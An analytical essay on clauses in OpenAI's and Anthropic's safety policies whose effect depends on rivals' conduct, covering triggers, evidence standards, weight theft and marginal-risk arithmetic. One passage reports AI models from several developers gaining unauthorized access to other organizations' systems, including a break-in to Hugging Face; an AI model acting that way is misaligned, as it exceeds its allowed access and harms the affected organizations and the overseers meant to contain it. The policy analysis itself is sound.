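# Clauses in AI developer policies that depend on what competitors can do

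## What these clauses are and how their parts fit together

A competitor-dependent clause is a provision in an AI developer's published policy whose effect changes with what another developer has built, released or safeguarded. The five main examples come from two companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has one in its Charter and another in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for models that could cause severe harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has three in Appendix A of its equivalent rulebook, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). All five are voluntary, and the companies that wrote them can change them. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

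### The problem the clauses answer

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a collective action problem. They might all be better off if every company were careful, but a company that is careful alone bears the full burden and may gain little from it.

How much one company's caution reduces risk when others don't match it depends on the kind of harm. Suppose three companies each offer a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and only one of them blocks such requests well. A would-be attacker can use one of the other two models, so the careful company has paid for protections that only briefly delay the attacker. For accidents, suppose instead that each company has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system (the numbers are invented). The chance of at least one failure is then about 27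 percent. If one company cuts its own chance to 1 percent, the total falls to about 20 percent, even if the others change nothing. So the claim that lone caution is wasted is fairly strong for misuse but much weaker for accidents.

Anthropic bases its policy on a broader version of the claim. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not happened yet. The argument relies on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a developer's model adds to what would happen anyway, given the other models people can use.

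A promise that weakens when rivals are careless can lead developers to lower their standards in turn. If two developers each promise to be only as careful as the other, and one relaxes a safeguard, the other may do the same. If it misjudges the change and goes slightly further, the first has grounds to relax its own safeguards again. Both OpenAI and Anthropic call this a race to the bottom and say they want their clauses to avoid it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, raises a related worry about the rewrite in which Anthropic stopped promising fixed protections regardless of its rivals: other companies may treat it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, GovAI still prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice. That seems right, because a conditional promise can let outsiders know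 in advance when it will weaken, unlike an unconditional promise that breaks under pressure. But outsiders benefit only if they can work out the conditions from the text.

Competitors can also push each other toward more responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, says that recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and tell the firms they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a company that races in order to lead on safety induces others to race too, and that by Amodei's own account a company can improve its rivals' practices from second place.

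A developer with such clauses can still choose to be cautious alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Appendix A leaves the company free to hold back in cases that its three clauses do not cover. A clause adds an obligation, or in the Preparedness Framework a permission, that outsiders can read beforehand.

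### Safeguards, thresholds and weights

Safeguards are measures that make harm from a model less likely. Developers train some of them into the model, such as refusal to help with weapons. They build others around it: filters that screen requests, monitoring for misuse, checks on who gets access, and security against theft.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two in each risk area it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

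Anthropic's most important threshold concerns the automation of AI research, and the company calls a model that crosses it "highly capable". The threshold is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with more acceleration likely to follow. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The company did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

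Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run and alter the model.

### Six parts of a clause

Take an invented developer called Larch, which has a model that finds and exploits flaws in software. Larch lets only vetted security firms use it. Its policy contains this sentence:

> If an outside laboratory confirms that a rival has released a comparable model without vetting its users, our safety committee may open our model to any registered business, and we will announce the change on the same day.

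In January a rival builds a comparable model but uses it only internally. Nothing changes at Larch, because the *trigger*, the fact about a rival that must be true for the clause to apply, is a release. If the sentence had used "built" instead of "released", the January event would have counted, and Larch would have needed a way to learn about it.

In March a newspaper reports that the rival is selling its model to anyone with a credit card. The trigger now holds, but Larch still cannot act because its *evidence standard*, how sure it must be that the trigger holds, requires confirmation by an outside laboratory. Until that confirmation arrives, Larch follows the *default*, which is to keep vetting its users.

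In April a laboratory tests the rival's model and confirms the report. The clause now permits, but does not require, the *action*, which is opening Larch's model to registered businesses. Larch is still not allowed to open it to everyone. The *decision-maker* is the safety committee, which could look at the same evidence and decline. If the committee agrees, Larch must publish the last part, the *announcement*, the same day. Customers, critics and other developers can then check Larch's reasoning, and some of those developers may have clauses of their own that depend on what Larch does.

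Real triggers vary in ways this example doesn't show. Some concern a single rival, while others require something to be true of every rival. Some require that an event has happened, which a developer may be able to prove by pointing to a product. Others require that nothing is about to happen, which a developer could prove only by knowing about the private work of every serious competitor. This difference makes the default important. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgment.

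Real clauses do not always have all six parts. OpenAI's Charter gives an example of a trigger but no evidence standard, and does not say who decides. Anthropic's appendix has an evidence standard for each clause but no announcement of its own. The clause in the Preparedness Framework is the most complete of the five, if one includes the decision-makers given elsewhere in the document.

### Which way each clause pushes

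The clauses differ most in the direction they push a developer. OpenAI's Charter tells it to stop when a careful rival is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless. In Anthropic's first scenario, the company holds back when it is ahead. In its other two scenarios, it raises its safeguards when rivals are careful, which is the reverse of the Preparedness Framework clause.

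| Clause | Trigger | Evidence standard | Default | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first | None stated | Keep competing | Stop competing and start assisting |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | "Rigorously confirm" | Keep safeguards as they are | May adjust safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival |
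| Anthropic, in the lead | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | "Clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | No delay under this clause | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| Anthropic, competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | "Strong evidence" | No matching under this clause | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay as needed |
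| Anthropic, general upleveling | A competitor uses a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | No extra effort under this clause | Make a significant effort to match it; delay is optional |

The default column shows what happens when a company lacks the evidence a clause calls for. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place if it cannot confirm that a rival has been careless. In the other four rows, a lack of evidence leads to less caution. OpenAI goes on competing if it cannot tell whether a careful project is close to AGI. If Anthropic cannot show that it leads, the clause does not make it wait, although other parts of its policy still apply. A high evidence standard therefore protects the public only where the clause would otherwise loosen a restriction.

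The word "every" in Anthropic's second scenario also matters, because one competitor with a highly capable model and weak protections is enough to lift the commitment, however careful the others are. OpenAI's clause openly permits a developer to do less after a rival's carelessness, while Anthropic's stops requiring it to do more. In practice, the two clauses could have more similar effects than this difference suggests.

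### What weight theft gives a thief

All five clauses depend on facts about rivals, including what they can do, and theft can change that suddenly. A rival that copies a finished model's weights gains that model's abilities without the long, expensive training run that others might have noticed.

*Undetected theft* is copying of weights that the victim does not know about. *Concealed theft* is copying that the victim knows about but has not made public. *Undisclosed theft* covers both, since other developers and the public cannot tell them apart. The distinction matters to the victim because it can update its estimate of its rivals' capabilities after a concealed theft, but after an undetected one it keeps applying its policy with an outdated estimate.

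A thief who has a model's weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The developer's filters, monitoring and power to close accounts depend on its own systems, so they do not protect a stolen copy. The copy keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but further training can remove them. OpenAI does something similar when it tests versions of its models that almost never refuse on safety grounds, to measure what a determined attacker could extract. This may require a separate variant of the model. Anthropic lists "stolen or modified model weights" among the routes to catastrophic harm that developers should guard against.

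The weights do not contain the know-how that produced them, which includes the training methods, the data, and the lessons of failed experiments. Developers guard these as separate secrets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new AI laws, lists model weights and training data as separate assets to protect. METR had unusually deep access for an evaluator, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it as information that could speed up other AI developers. An intruder who gets deep enough to copy weights might also copy some of this know-how, but would have to take it separately.

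The thief also does not get computing power. A few copies of a model may run on modest hardware, but serving millions of users, or setting thousands of copies to work on research, takes a great many chips. The thief does not get the victim's next model either. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of a rival when the rival copies its best model. The developer's lead, measured by the best model each holds, falls to zero that day. If the developer finishes a better model four months later and the rival has not managed to improve on its copy, the developer is ahead again. A rival that uses distillation, training its own model on the outputs of someone else's, also has to keep collecting outputs, and usually ends up with only part of the original's ability.

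These limits on what a thief gains are weakest for highly capable models, which are the ones that the first two of Anthropic's clauses concern. A model that could do the work of a whole research staff would substitute for the know-how the thief lacks, and with enough chips the thief could use it to build the next model.

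## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory. In it, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI's critics call this the stop-and-assist commitment.

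The reasoning is that two careful developers near AGI may each skip tests because the other might finish first. If one drops out and lends its people to the other, the remaining developer can slow down without losing. This works only if no third developer is close behind. If a careless one is, the remaining developer still has to hurry, though with extra help.

OpenAI's mission allows it to step aside, since the company will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps someone else build beneficial AGI. But OpenAI also argues in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have much effect on how AGI turns out. The people who would have to apply the clause are therefore also responsible for keeping any rival from getting far enough ahead to trigger it.

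### Whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious

OpenAI does not define "value-aligned". The term could mean that a project shares OpenAI's goals, or that it serves humanity's interests, which a rival might do while disagreeing with OpenAI about a great deal. The most workable reading draws on the Charter's other promises. Under this reading, a project is value-aligned if it would use AGI for the benefit of all and avoid uses that harm people or "unduly concentrate power".

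Even with that test, people could disagree about Anthropic, the most obvious candidate. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted access to its AI for military use, and OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War (Desmarais 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). People who fear military misuse of AI would count the refusal in Anthropic's favor, while those who think a private company should not overrule an elected government on defense might count it against Anthropic. OpenAI would have to make this judgment itself, having accepted the kind of customer that Anthropic had just turned down.

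"Safety-conscious" is a weaker requirement than "safe". A developer that publishes a safety policy, employs safety researchers and sometimes delays a release would probably meet it. It is less clear what should count against a developer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and AI safety advocates that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after the companies accidentally left them in environments that were not sealed off. OpenAI had a similar but more serious incident in July 2026, when its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If one such accident disqualifies a project, there may be no leading developer that OpenAI could be obliged to assist, but if it doesn't, the condition excludes few serious companies.

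Since the clause has no evidence standard, OpenAI can keep competing simply by not concluding that a rival meets these two conditions.

### Close to AGI, and ahead of OpenAI

OpenAI says the clause might apply, for example, when a rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It calls this a typical condition but does not commit to it.

A rival with a chance just above 50 percent could easily fail. If its chance of success were the same every year, it would need about 29 percent a year to reach even odds over two years, and there would be a 25 percent chance that it still had not built AGI after four. OpenAI would have given up its own attempt for a project that might take far longer than expected, or never finish. The low threshold still makes some sense, because a developer that waited for near-certainty would withdraw only at the very end of the race, when there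 was little time left to use for safety.

The example also leaves out how close OpenAI is. Suppose the rival has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has an 80 percent chance. The rival meets the condition, but it has only about a 36 percent chance of building AGI first, assuming each company's odds are independent and stay constant over time. The words "before we do" should presumably prevent the clause from applying here, but they are ambiguous. They could mean that the rival gets close to AGI first, in which case a one-month lead is enough, or that the rival will probably build AGI first, in which case OpenAI can ignore a lead that it expects to make up.

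It is also unclear whether OpenAI thinks it has already reached AGI. Its president, Greg Brockman, put progress toward AGI at 80 percent during the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman (*Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, 2026). On 3 September, at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted by the technology writer Siegler).

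If OpenAI has built AGI, no rival can come close to building it first, and the promise no longer applies. OpenAI could end its obligation by announcing that it had succeeded. Until recently, Microsoft, a major investor, had a reason to challenge such an announcement, because under its agreement with OpenAI, its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have lapsed once AGI arrived. The software developer Willison (2026), who traced the wording of that provision over the years, found that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026. Microsoft now has much less reason to dispute a premature claim.

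### The argument that the clause already applies

The March 2026 blog post *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* argues that OpenAI meets its own condition and should stop competing. It notes that Altman's forecasts by then put AGI about two years away, and that OpenAI's flagship models trailed those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards. The post is mainly about the gap between OpenAI's founding ideals and its economic incentives, but its argument also deserves a literal answer.

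The argument is stronger than it may look. If Altman expects OpenAI to build AGI in about two years, he can't easily claim that companies with better models are much further from it. But a leaderboard compares only released models, and any of the three companies might have a better unreleased one. A narrow lead on a leaderboard also doesn't show who will reach AGI first. Finally, the argument works only if Anthropic or Google counts as value-aligned and safety-conscious, which leaderboards don't measure.

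If two rivals were ahead, OpenAI would also have to choose whether to help one or both. If it helped only Anthropic, it would be working against Google, which might also qualify for its help. If it helped both, they would still be racing each other, possibly faster.

OpenAI has given little public indication of how it regards the obligation, as Not For Private Gain observed in September 2026. Its leaders' statements about their own progress are the closest thing to a reply. Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he and Brockman are right, no rival reached AGI first, and the March argument fails. If they are too optimistic about their own models but right that AGI is near, several companies probably have a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. OpenAI would then need the vaguer conditions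 to explain why it is still competing.

### What stopping and assisting would involve

"Stop competing" could mean closing ChatGPT or ending only the training runs aimed at AGI. The second reading fits the Charter better, since OpenAI's stated concern there is the last stage of AGI development. But if OpenAI kept selling AI services, it would still compete with the rival for customers and chips.

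"Assist" is even vaguer. OpenAI could send safety researchers to test the rival's models, or it could send engineers to help finish them sooner. Only the first clearly serves the clause's purpose. OpenAI could also lend computing power. Axios reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at its Stargate site in Texas, and a rival that borrowed them could run longer safety tests or train a bigger model. Sharing model weights would be the most drastic form of help, because OpenAI could later recall its staff or end a lease on chips but could not take back a copied model. OpenAI might also assist a project that had come close to AGI by stealing OpenAI's own weights.

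The Charter leaves all of this to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it can't assist a rival that doesn't want its help. A rival might well refuse if it expected OpenAI's staff to learn its secrets. The Charter also sets no deadline for reaching an agreement, and OpenAI does not say whether it would stop training during negotiations, so the race could continue unchanged if they were slow.

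Much smaller agreements have failed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies planned to test each other's models, but the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors not to compete. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. These are allegations, and they concern a slowdown rather than one company's withdrawal. But a written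 agreement that OpenAI would stop competing and assist a rival would give a plaintiff stronger evidence than public remarks do. OpenAI would face less legal risk if it stopped by its own decision and limited its assistance to safety work. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) cites OpenAI's head of policy as saying that the three companies had already been working together on safety.

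If two developers had the same clause, read literally, they could not each owe the other assistance, because only one can come close to building AGI before the other. But each has to act on its own estimate of who is ahead. If each believed the other was ahead, both would stop and offer to help, and they would presumably discover the mistake as soon as they began to negotiate. They might then merge. If each believed it was ahead, neither would stop or have a reason to contact the other. This second mistake seems more likely, since companies have commercial reasons to think well of their own prospects. The problem is hypothetical for now because Anthropic has made no matching promise.

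### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

The clause came closest to being tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, having just fired Altman, held talks with Anthropic about merging the two companies. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist, later described the talks in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". According to the Marketing AI Institute, the merger would probably have put Amodei in charge of the combined company. The talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles", which the institute thinks probably involved the two companies' agreements with investors. Sutskever said Helen Toner, then a board member, had suggested the merger, but she publicly disputed this.

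A merger would have had much the same effect as the clause, because OpenAI would have stopped competing with a safety-minded rival and started working with it. But nothing in the reported testimony suggests that anyone cited the clause, or that the board thought Anthropic was close to AGI. The board had just removed OpenAI's chief executive and seems to have been looking for a way to keep the company running. The firing was not based on the Charter either. At the trial in May 2026, Toner attributed it to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, as Fortune (2026) reported.

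The episode is therefore weak evidence about when OpenAI would consider the clause triggered, but better evidence about whether a board could carry it out. Sutskever had helped to remove Altman, but he testified that he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, to try to keep the company from being destroyed. A board that told its staff to start working for a competitor could face a similar revolt. It would also face far more investors, with far more money at stake, than the board did in 2023.

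### Legal standing since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding documents. The original nonprofit kept control of it, including the sole power to appoint its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, each agreed not to object to the change in return for a list of commitments, and both lists mention the Charter.

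Delaware's terms are stronger than California's. They include "using the principles in the 'OpenAI Charter'" to carry out the company's mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agrees only that it "will publish" the Charter, which the parties describe as containing the principles the company will use. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office calling the Charter "one of the key concessions".

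The coalition reads these terms as renewing the stop-and-assist promise. But it adds that the promise would legally bind OpenAI only if the company wrote it into its certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and OpenAI has not done so. California could sue OpenAI in San Francisco for breaking the memorandum. It would have a straightforward case if OpenAI took the Charter down, but getting a judge to order OpenAI to assist Anthropic would be much harder because OpenAI left so many of the clause's terms undefined.

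OpenAI may also be able to rewrite the Charter without telling state regulators in advance. It must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's rights as a shareholder, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The list does not include edits to the Charter. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might or might not include them. The attorneys general would be more likely to learn of a merger with a rival beforehand, because it would probably involve a change of control. The nonprofit would also have to approve in writing any sale of material assets, which could matter if assistance meant transferring a large part of OpenAI's computing power.

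OpenAI's agreements with the two states may matter more for how its directors must decide. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If ceasing to compete and assisting a rival is such an issue, the directors could not refuse on the ground that it would ruin investors. The promise appears under "Long-term safety" in the Charter, which supports that reading. However, Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". The mission also gives directors little guidance about caution. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured. A director would therefore naturally look to the Charter.

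The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases, so it could enforce part of a decision to stop competing. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested delays twice. The attorneys general's terms do not give the committee power to order OpenAI to help a rival.

Even the nonprofit has a financial reason to keep OpenAI in the race. Not For Private Gain values the nonprofit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, much of which it could lose if OpenAI conceded. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the coalition worries that this gives it a reason to favor speed. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the new structure. The company's shareholders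 can remove up to a third of its directors in any twelve-month period by a two-thirds vote.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist promise is not among them. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He does not say what would trigger this, and OpenAI would not have to give up its own attempt to build AGI.

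In November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under such an agreement, OpenAI would slow down together with its rivals, whereas under the Charter it would stop competing and leave one of them to continue.

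The new principles also address a different concern. In 2018 OpenAI was worried about a race and wanted to concentrate effort in one careful project. In 2026 Altman warns against a future in which a "small handful of companies" control superintelligence, and wants power spread widely instead. Lending OpenAI's staff and chips to the leading developer would help create the concentration he warns about. That is a reason other than profit for dropping the promise, though Altman does not make this argument.

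Desmarais took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival, but Altman did not announce that the principles replaced the Charter. He also promised in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", so OpenAI should have announced it if it meant to withdraw the clause. However, in its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) describes its work as "guided by five core principles", which are the ones Altman listed.

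The Charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the clause intact, when Not For Private Gain checked the company's compliance with the attorneys general's terms in September 2026. The coalition asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on its mission, due soon after, whether it still stands by the promise, and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. The coalition had already asked in November 2025 how the clause would work in practice.

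## OpenAI's option to adjust safeguards when a rival releases without them

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, introduced a clause under the heading "Marginal risk" that says OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system with weak protections. Unlike the clause in OpenAI's Charter, this one can't be triggered by a rival that takes adequate precautions. OpenAI reasons that such a system raises the risk of severe harm whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards can prevent less of that harm. OpenAI avoids the word "lower", but the conditions it attaches would make no sense for an increase in safeguards.

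### What has to be true before OpenAI can adjust

The rival's system must reach the High or Critical threshold in one of the three areas OpenAI tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). The rival must also lack safeguards "comparable" to those OpenAI has committed to. This is hard to judge because the framework accepts several arguments that a model is safe from malicious users. A developer can argue that the model reliably refuses them, that monitoring catches them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A rival that trained few refusals into its model but sold it only to vetted laboratories might be well protected, even if its safeguards appeared weaker than OpenAI's.

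OpenAI then has to "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. A forecast would not be enough, since the clause refers to something that "has occurred". But OpenAI doesn't say what counts as rigorous, or whether anyone outside the company has to agree.

Even with confirmation, OpenAI must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Under the framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must also publicly say that it is making the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival developer's, and share information to support that claim. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that overall risk must not increase, but OpenAI's condition is weaker because OpenAI might not consider a small increase meaningful.

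An adjustment can cover only the risk area in which the rival lacked safeguards, so a rival's release of a model without biology safeguards would not let OpenAI relax its cybersecurity safeguards. Within one area, the limits are less clear. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a rival's release allowed OpenAI to settle for weaker ones, the clause might shorten that halt as well as ease a release.

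Rivals' releases can't change whether OpenAI rates a model's biological danger as High, because OpenAI measures the help the model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. They can affect only the safeguards OpenAI applies to the model. OpenAI does not say whether it would restore those safeguards if a rival later improved its own.

### Released, or only developed

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes a narrower trigger than the framework itself. In the announcement, the trigger applies if another developer "releases" a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework covers a rival that might "develop or release" one, so a company that built a powerful hacking model and kept it for its own staff could also give OpenAI grounds to adjust.

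OpenAI has some reason to count unreleased systems, because a model can escape from a test environment before anyone sells it, and a model that automates AI research does most of its work inside the company that built it. But the public can't misuse a model it can't access, so a rival's unreleased model gives OpenAI a much weaker justification for loosening its protections against misuse. It is also much harder to confirm what the rival has. The framework's longer wording presumably governs, since the framework is the policy and the announcement only summarizes it. Still, an adjustment based on an unreleased system would surprise anyone who had read only the announcement.

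The announcement is stricter in two other ways. It says OpenAI would "first" take the steps it lists, including the public acknowledgement, whereas the framework does not say when the acknowledgement must come. It also says OpenAI would confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed". If a rival released a system without safeguards and attackers ignored it, the release would satisfy the framework's wording but arguably not the announcement's.

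The framework also lets rivals influence OpenAI's safeguards in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that reviews each major launch, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments." It looks at other companies' dangerous models and at public evidence of how well those companies protect them. This review counts only deployed models, but it doesn't require rigorous confirmation, an announcement, or a promise to remain more protective than other companies.

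In principle, the group is applying a fixed standard here, while the marginal-risk clause changes the standard. In practice the difference could be slight, because if the group believes that attackers already have good alternatives, it might accept filters that it would otherwise have sent back for more work. Outsiders would learn of this only if OpenAI mentioned it when explaining the launch.

### The marginal-risk argument in numbers

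Suppose Larch, the invented developer with the hacking model, has a 1 percent chance each year of enabling a severe attack, and a rival with weaker safeguards has a 10 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe attack in a given year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or 10.9 percent. If Larch then relaxes its customer vetting and its own risk rises to 3 percent, the total becomes 1 − (0.97 × 0.90), or 12.7 percent. Larch is still much safer than its rival, but the total has risen by 1.8 percentage points, nearly as much as Larch's own risk.

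Now suppose 90 percent of the attackers behind that increase would otherwise have used the rival's model, with equal success. Only the attacks by the other 10 percent are new, so the total rises by about 0.2 points. In general, the total rises by roughly *d* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*), where *d* is the increase in Larch's own risk, *r* is the rival's risk, and *s* is the share of attackers who would have switched.

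| Rival's yearly risk | Share of attackers who would have used the rival's model | Rise in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 0% | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 50% | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 90% | 0.2 points |

Tripling the rival's risk barely strengthens Larch's case, but a high rate of substitution is almost enough to establish it. OpenAI therefore has to show that the people who would misuse its own model could and would use the rival's instead, not just that the rival is dangerous.

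Even in the favorable case, yearly risk rises by 0.2 percentage points. If a severe attack kills 5,000 people, that means about nine more expected deaths a year, compared with about 90 without substitution. OpenAI does not say whether it would call nine a meaningful increase.

A 90 percent rate of substitution is also a strong assumption. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, have access to it, and find it about as useful. Some might try both, in which case a second unguarded model gives them another chance after the first fails or its developer bans them. Evidence that a rival's model scores as well as OpenAI's on a hacking test would not show how many attackers would switch.

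The calculation also changes if the rival tightens its safeguards. Suppose this cuts the rival's risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. If Larch had never relaxed its own safeguards, the total would fall to about 2 percent. If Larch has relaxed them and keeps them relaxed, the total falls only to about 4 percent, because Larch's customers no longer have an equally unguarded alternative and all of Larch's extra risk now adds to the total. The adjustment added little risk when Larch made it but now roughly doubles the total, so it matters that OpenAI's clause has no rule for reversing one.

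When two developers are careless, each can also excuse itself by saying, correctly, that if it alone became careful, most attackers would move to the other. Each one's marginal risk is then small, although together they are responsible for nearly all of the harm. So marginal risk is a reasonable guide for a company that can't influence its rivals, but a poor one for an industry deciding how careful to be. OpenAI falls between these cases because it can't set its rivals' safeguards, but some of them watch what it does and may follow.

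### Safeguards that substitution does not reach

The framework distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developer did not intend. Substitution applies to the first kind, because users can switch to a rival's model. Accidents with misaligned models at two companies do separate damage, so *s* in the formula above is zero or close to it for such accidents. But the clause lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area", without limiting this to safeguards against misuse. Only the condition on overall risk would stop OpenAI from citing a rival's chatbot released without safeguards to justify weaker containment of its own models.

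The case for relaxing security against theft depends on how the rival released its model. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little from stealing OpenAI's. If the rival only sells access through its own servers, it can still ban users and add filters, so OpenAI's weights remain worth stealing.

The argument applies least well to AI self-improvement. At the High level, the only safeguard the framework requires in this area is security, and at the Critical level the danger is that AI research becomes too fast for people to oversee. A rival that automates its research carelessly may well put OpenAI under pressure to do the same, but that would create a second poorly supervised research program, and stopping either one would still remove a risk.

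### Criticisms and OpenAI's protections

One obvine objection is that the clause invites a race to the bottom. OpenAI answers this by promising to stay more protective than the careless developer, which rules out the simplest kind of spiral. If two developers had identical clauses and measured safeguards accurately, they could not keep undercutting each other, because neither could drop below the other's current level.

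However, the promise ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of whichever developer it cites. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and four developers scored 8 while a fifth scored 2. The promise alone would allow all four to drop to 3, since each could still truthfully say it was more protective than the fifth. Most of the industry would then have safeguards nearly as weak as the worst developer's. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

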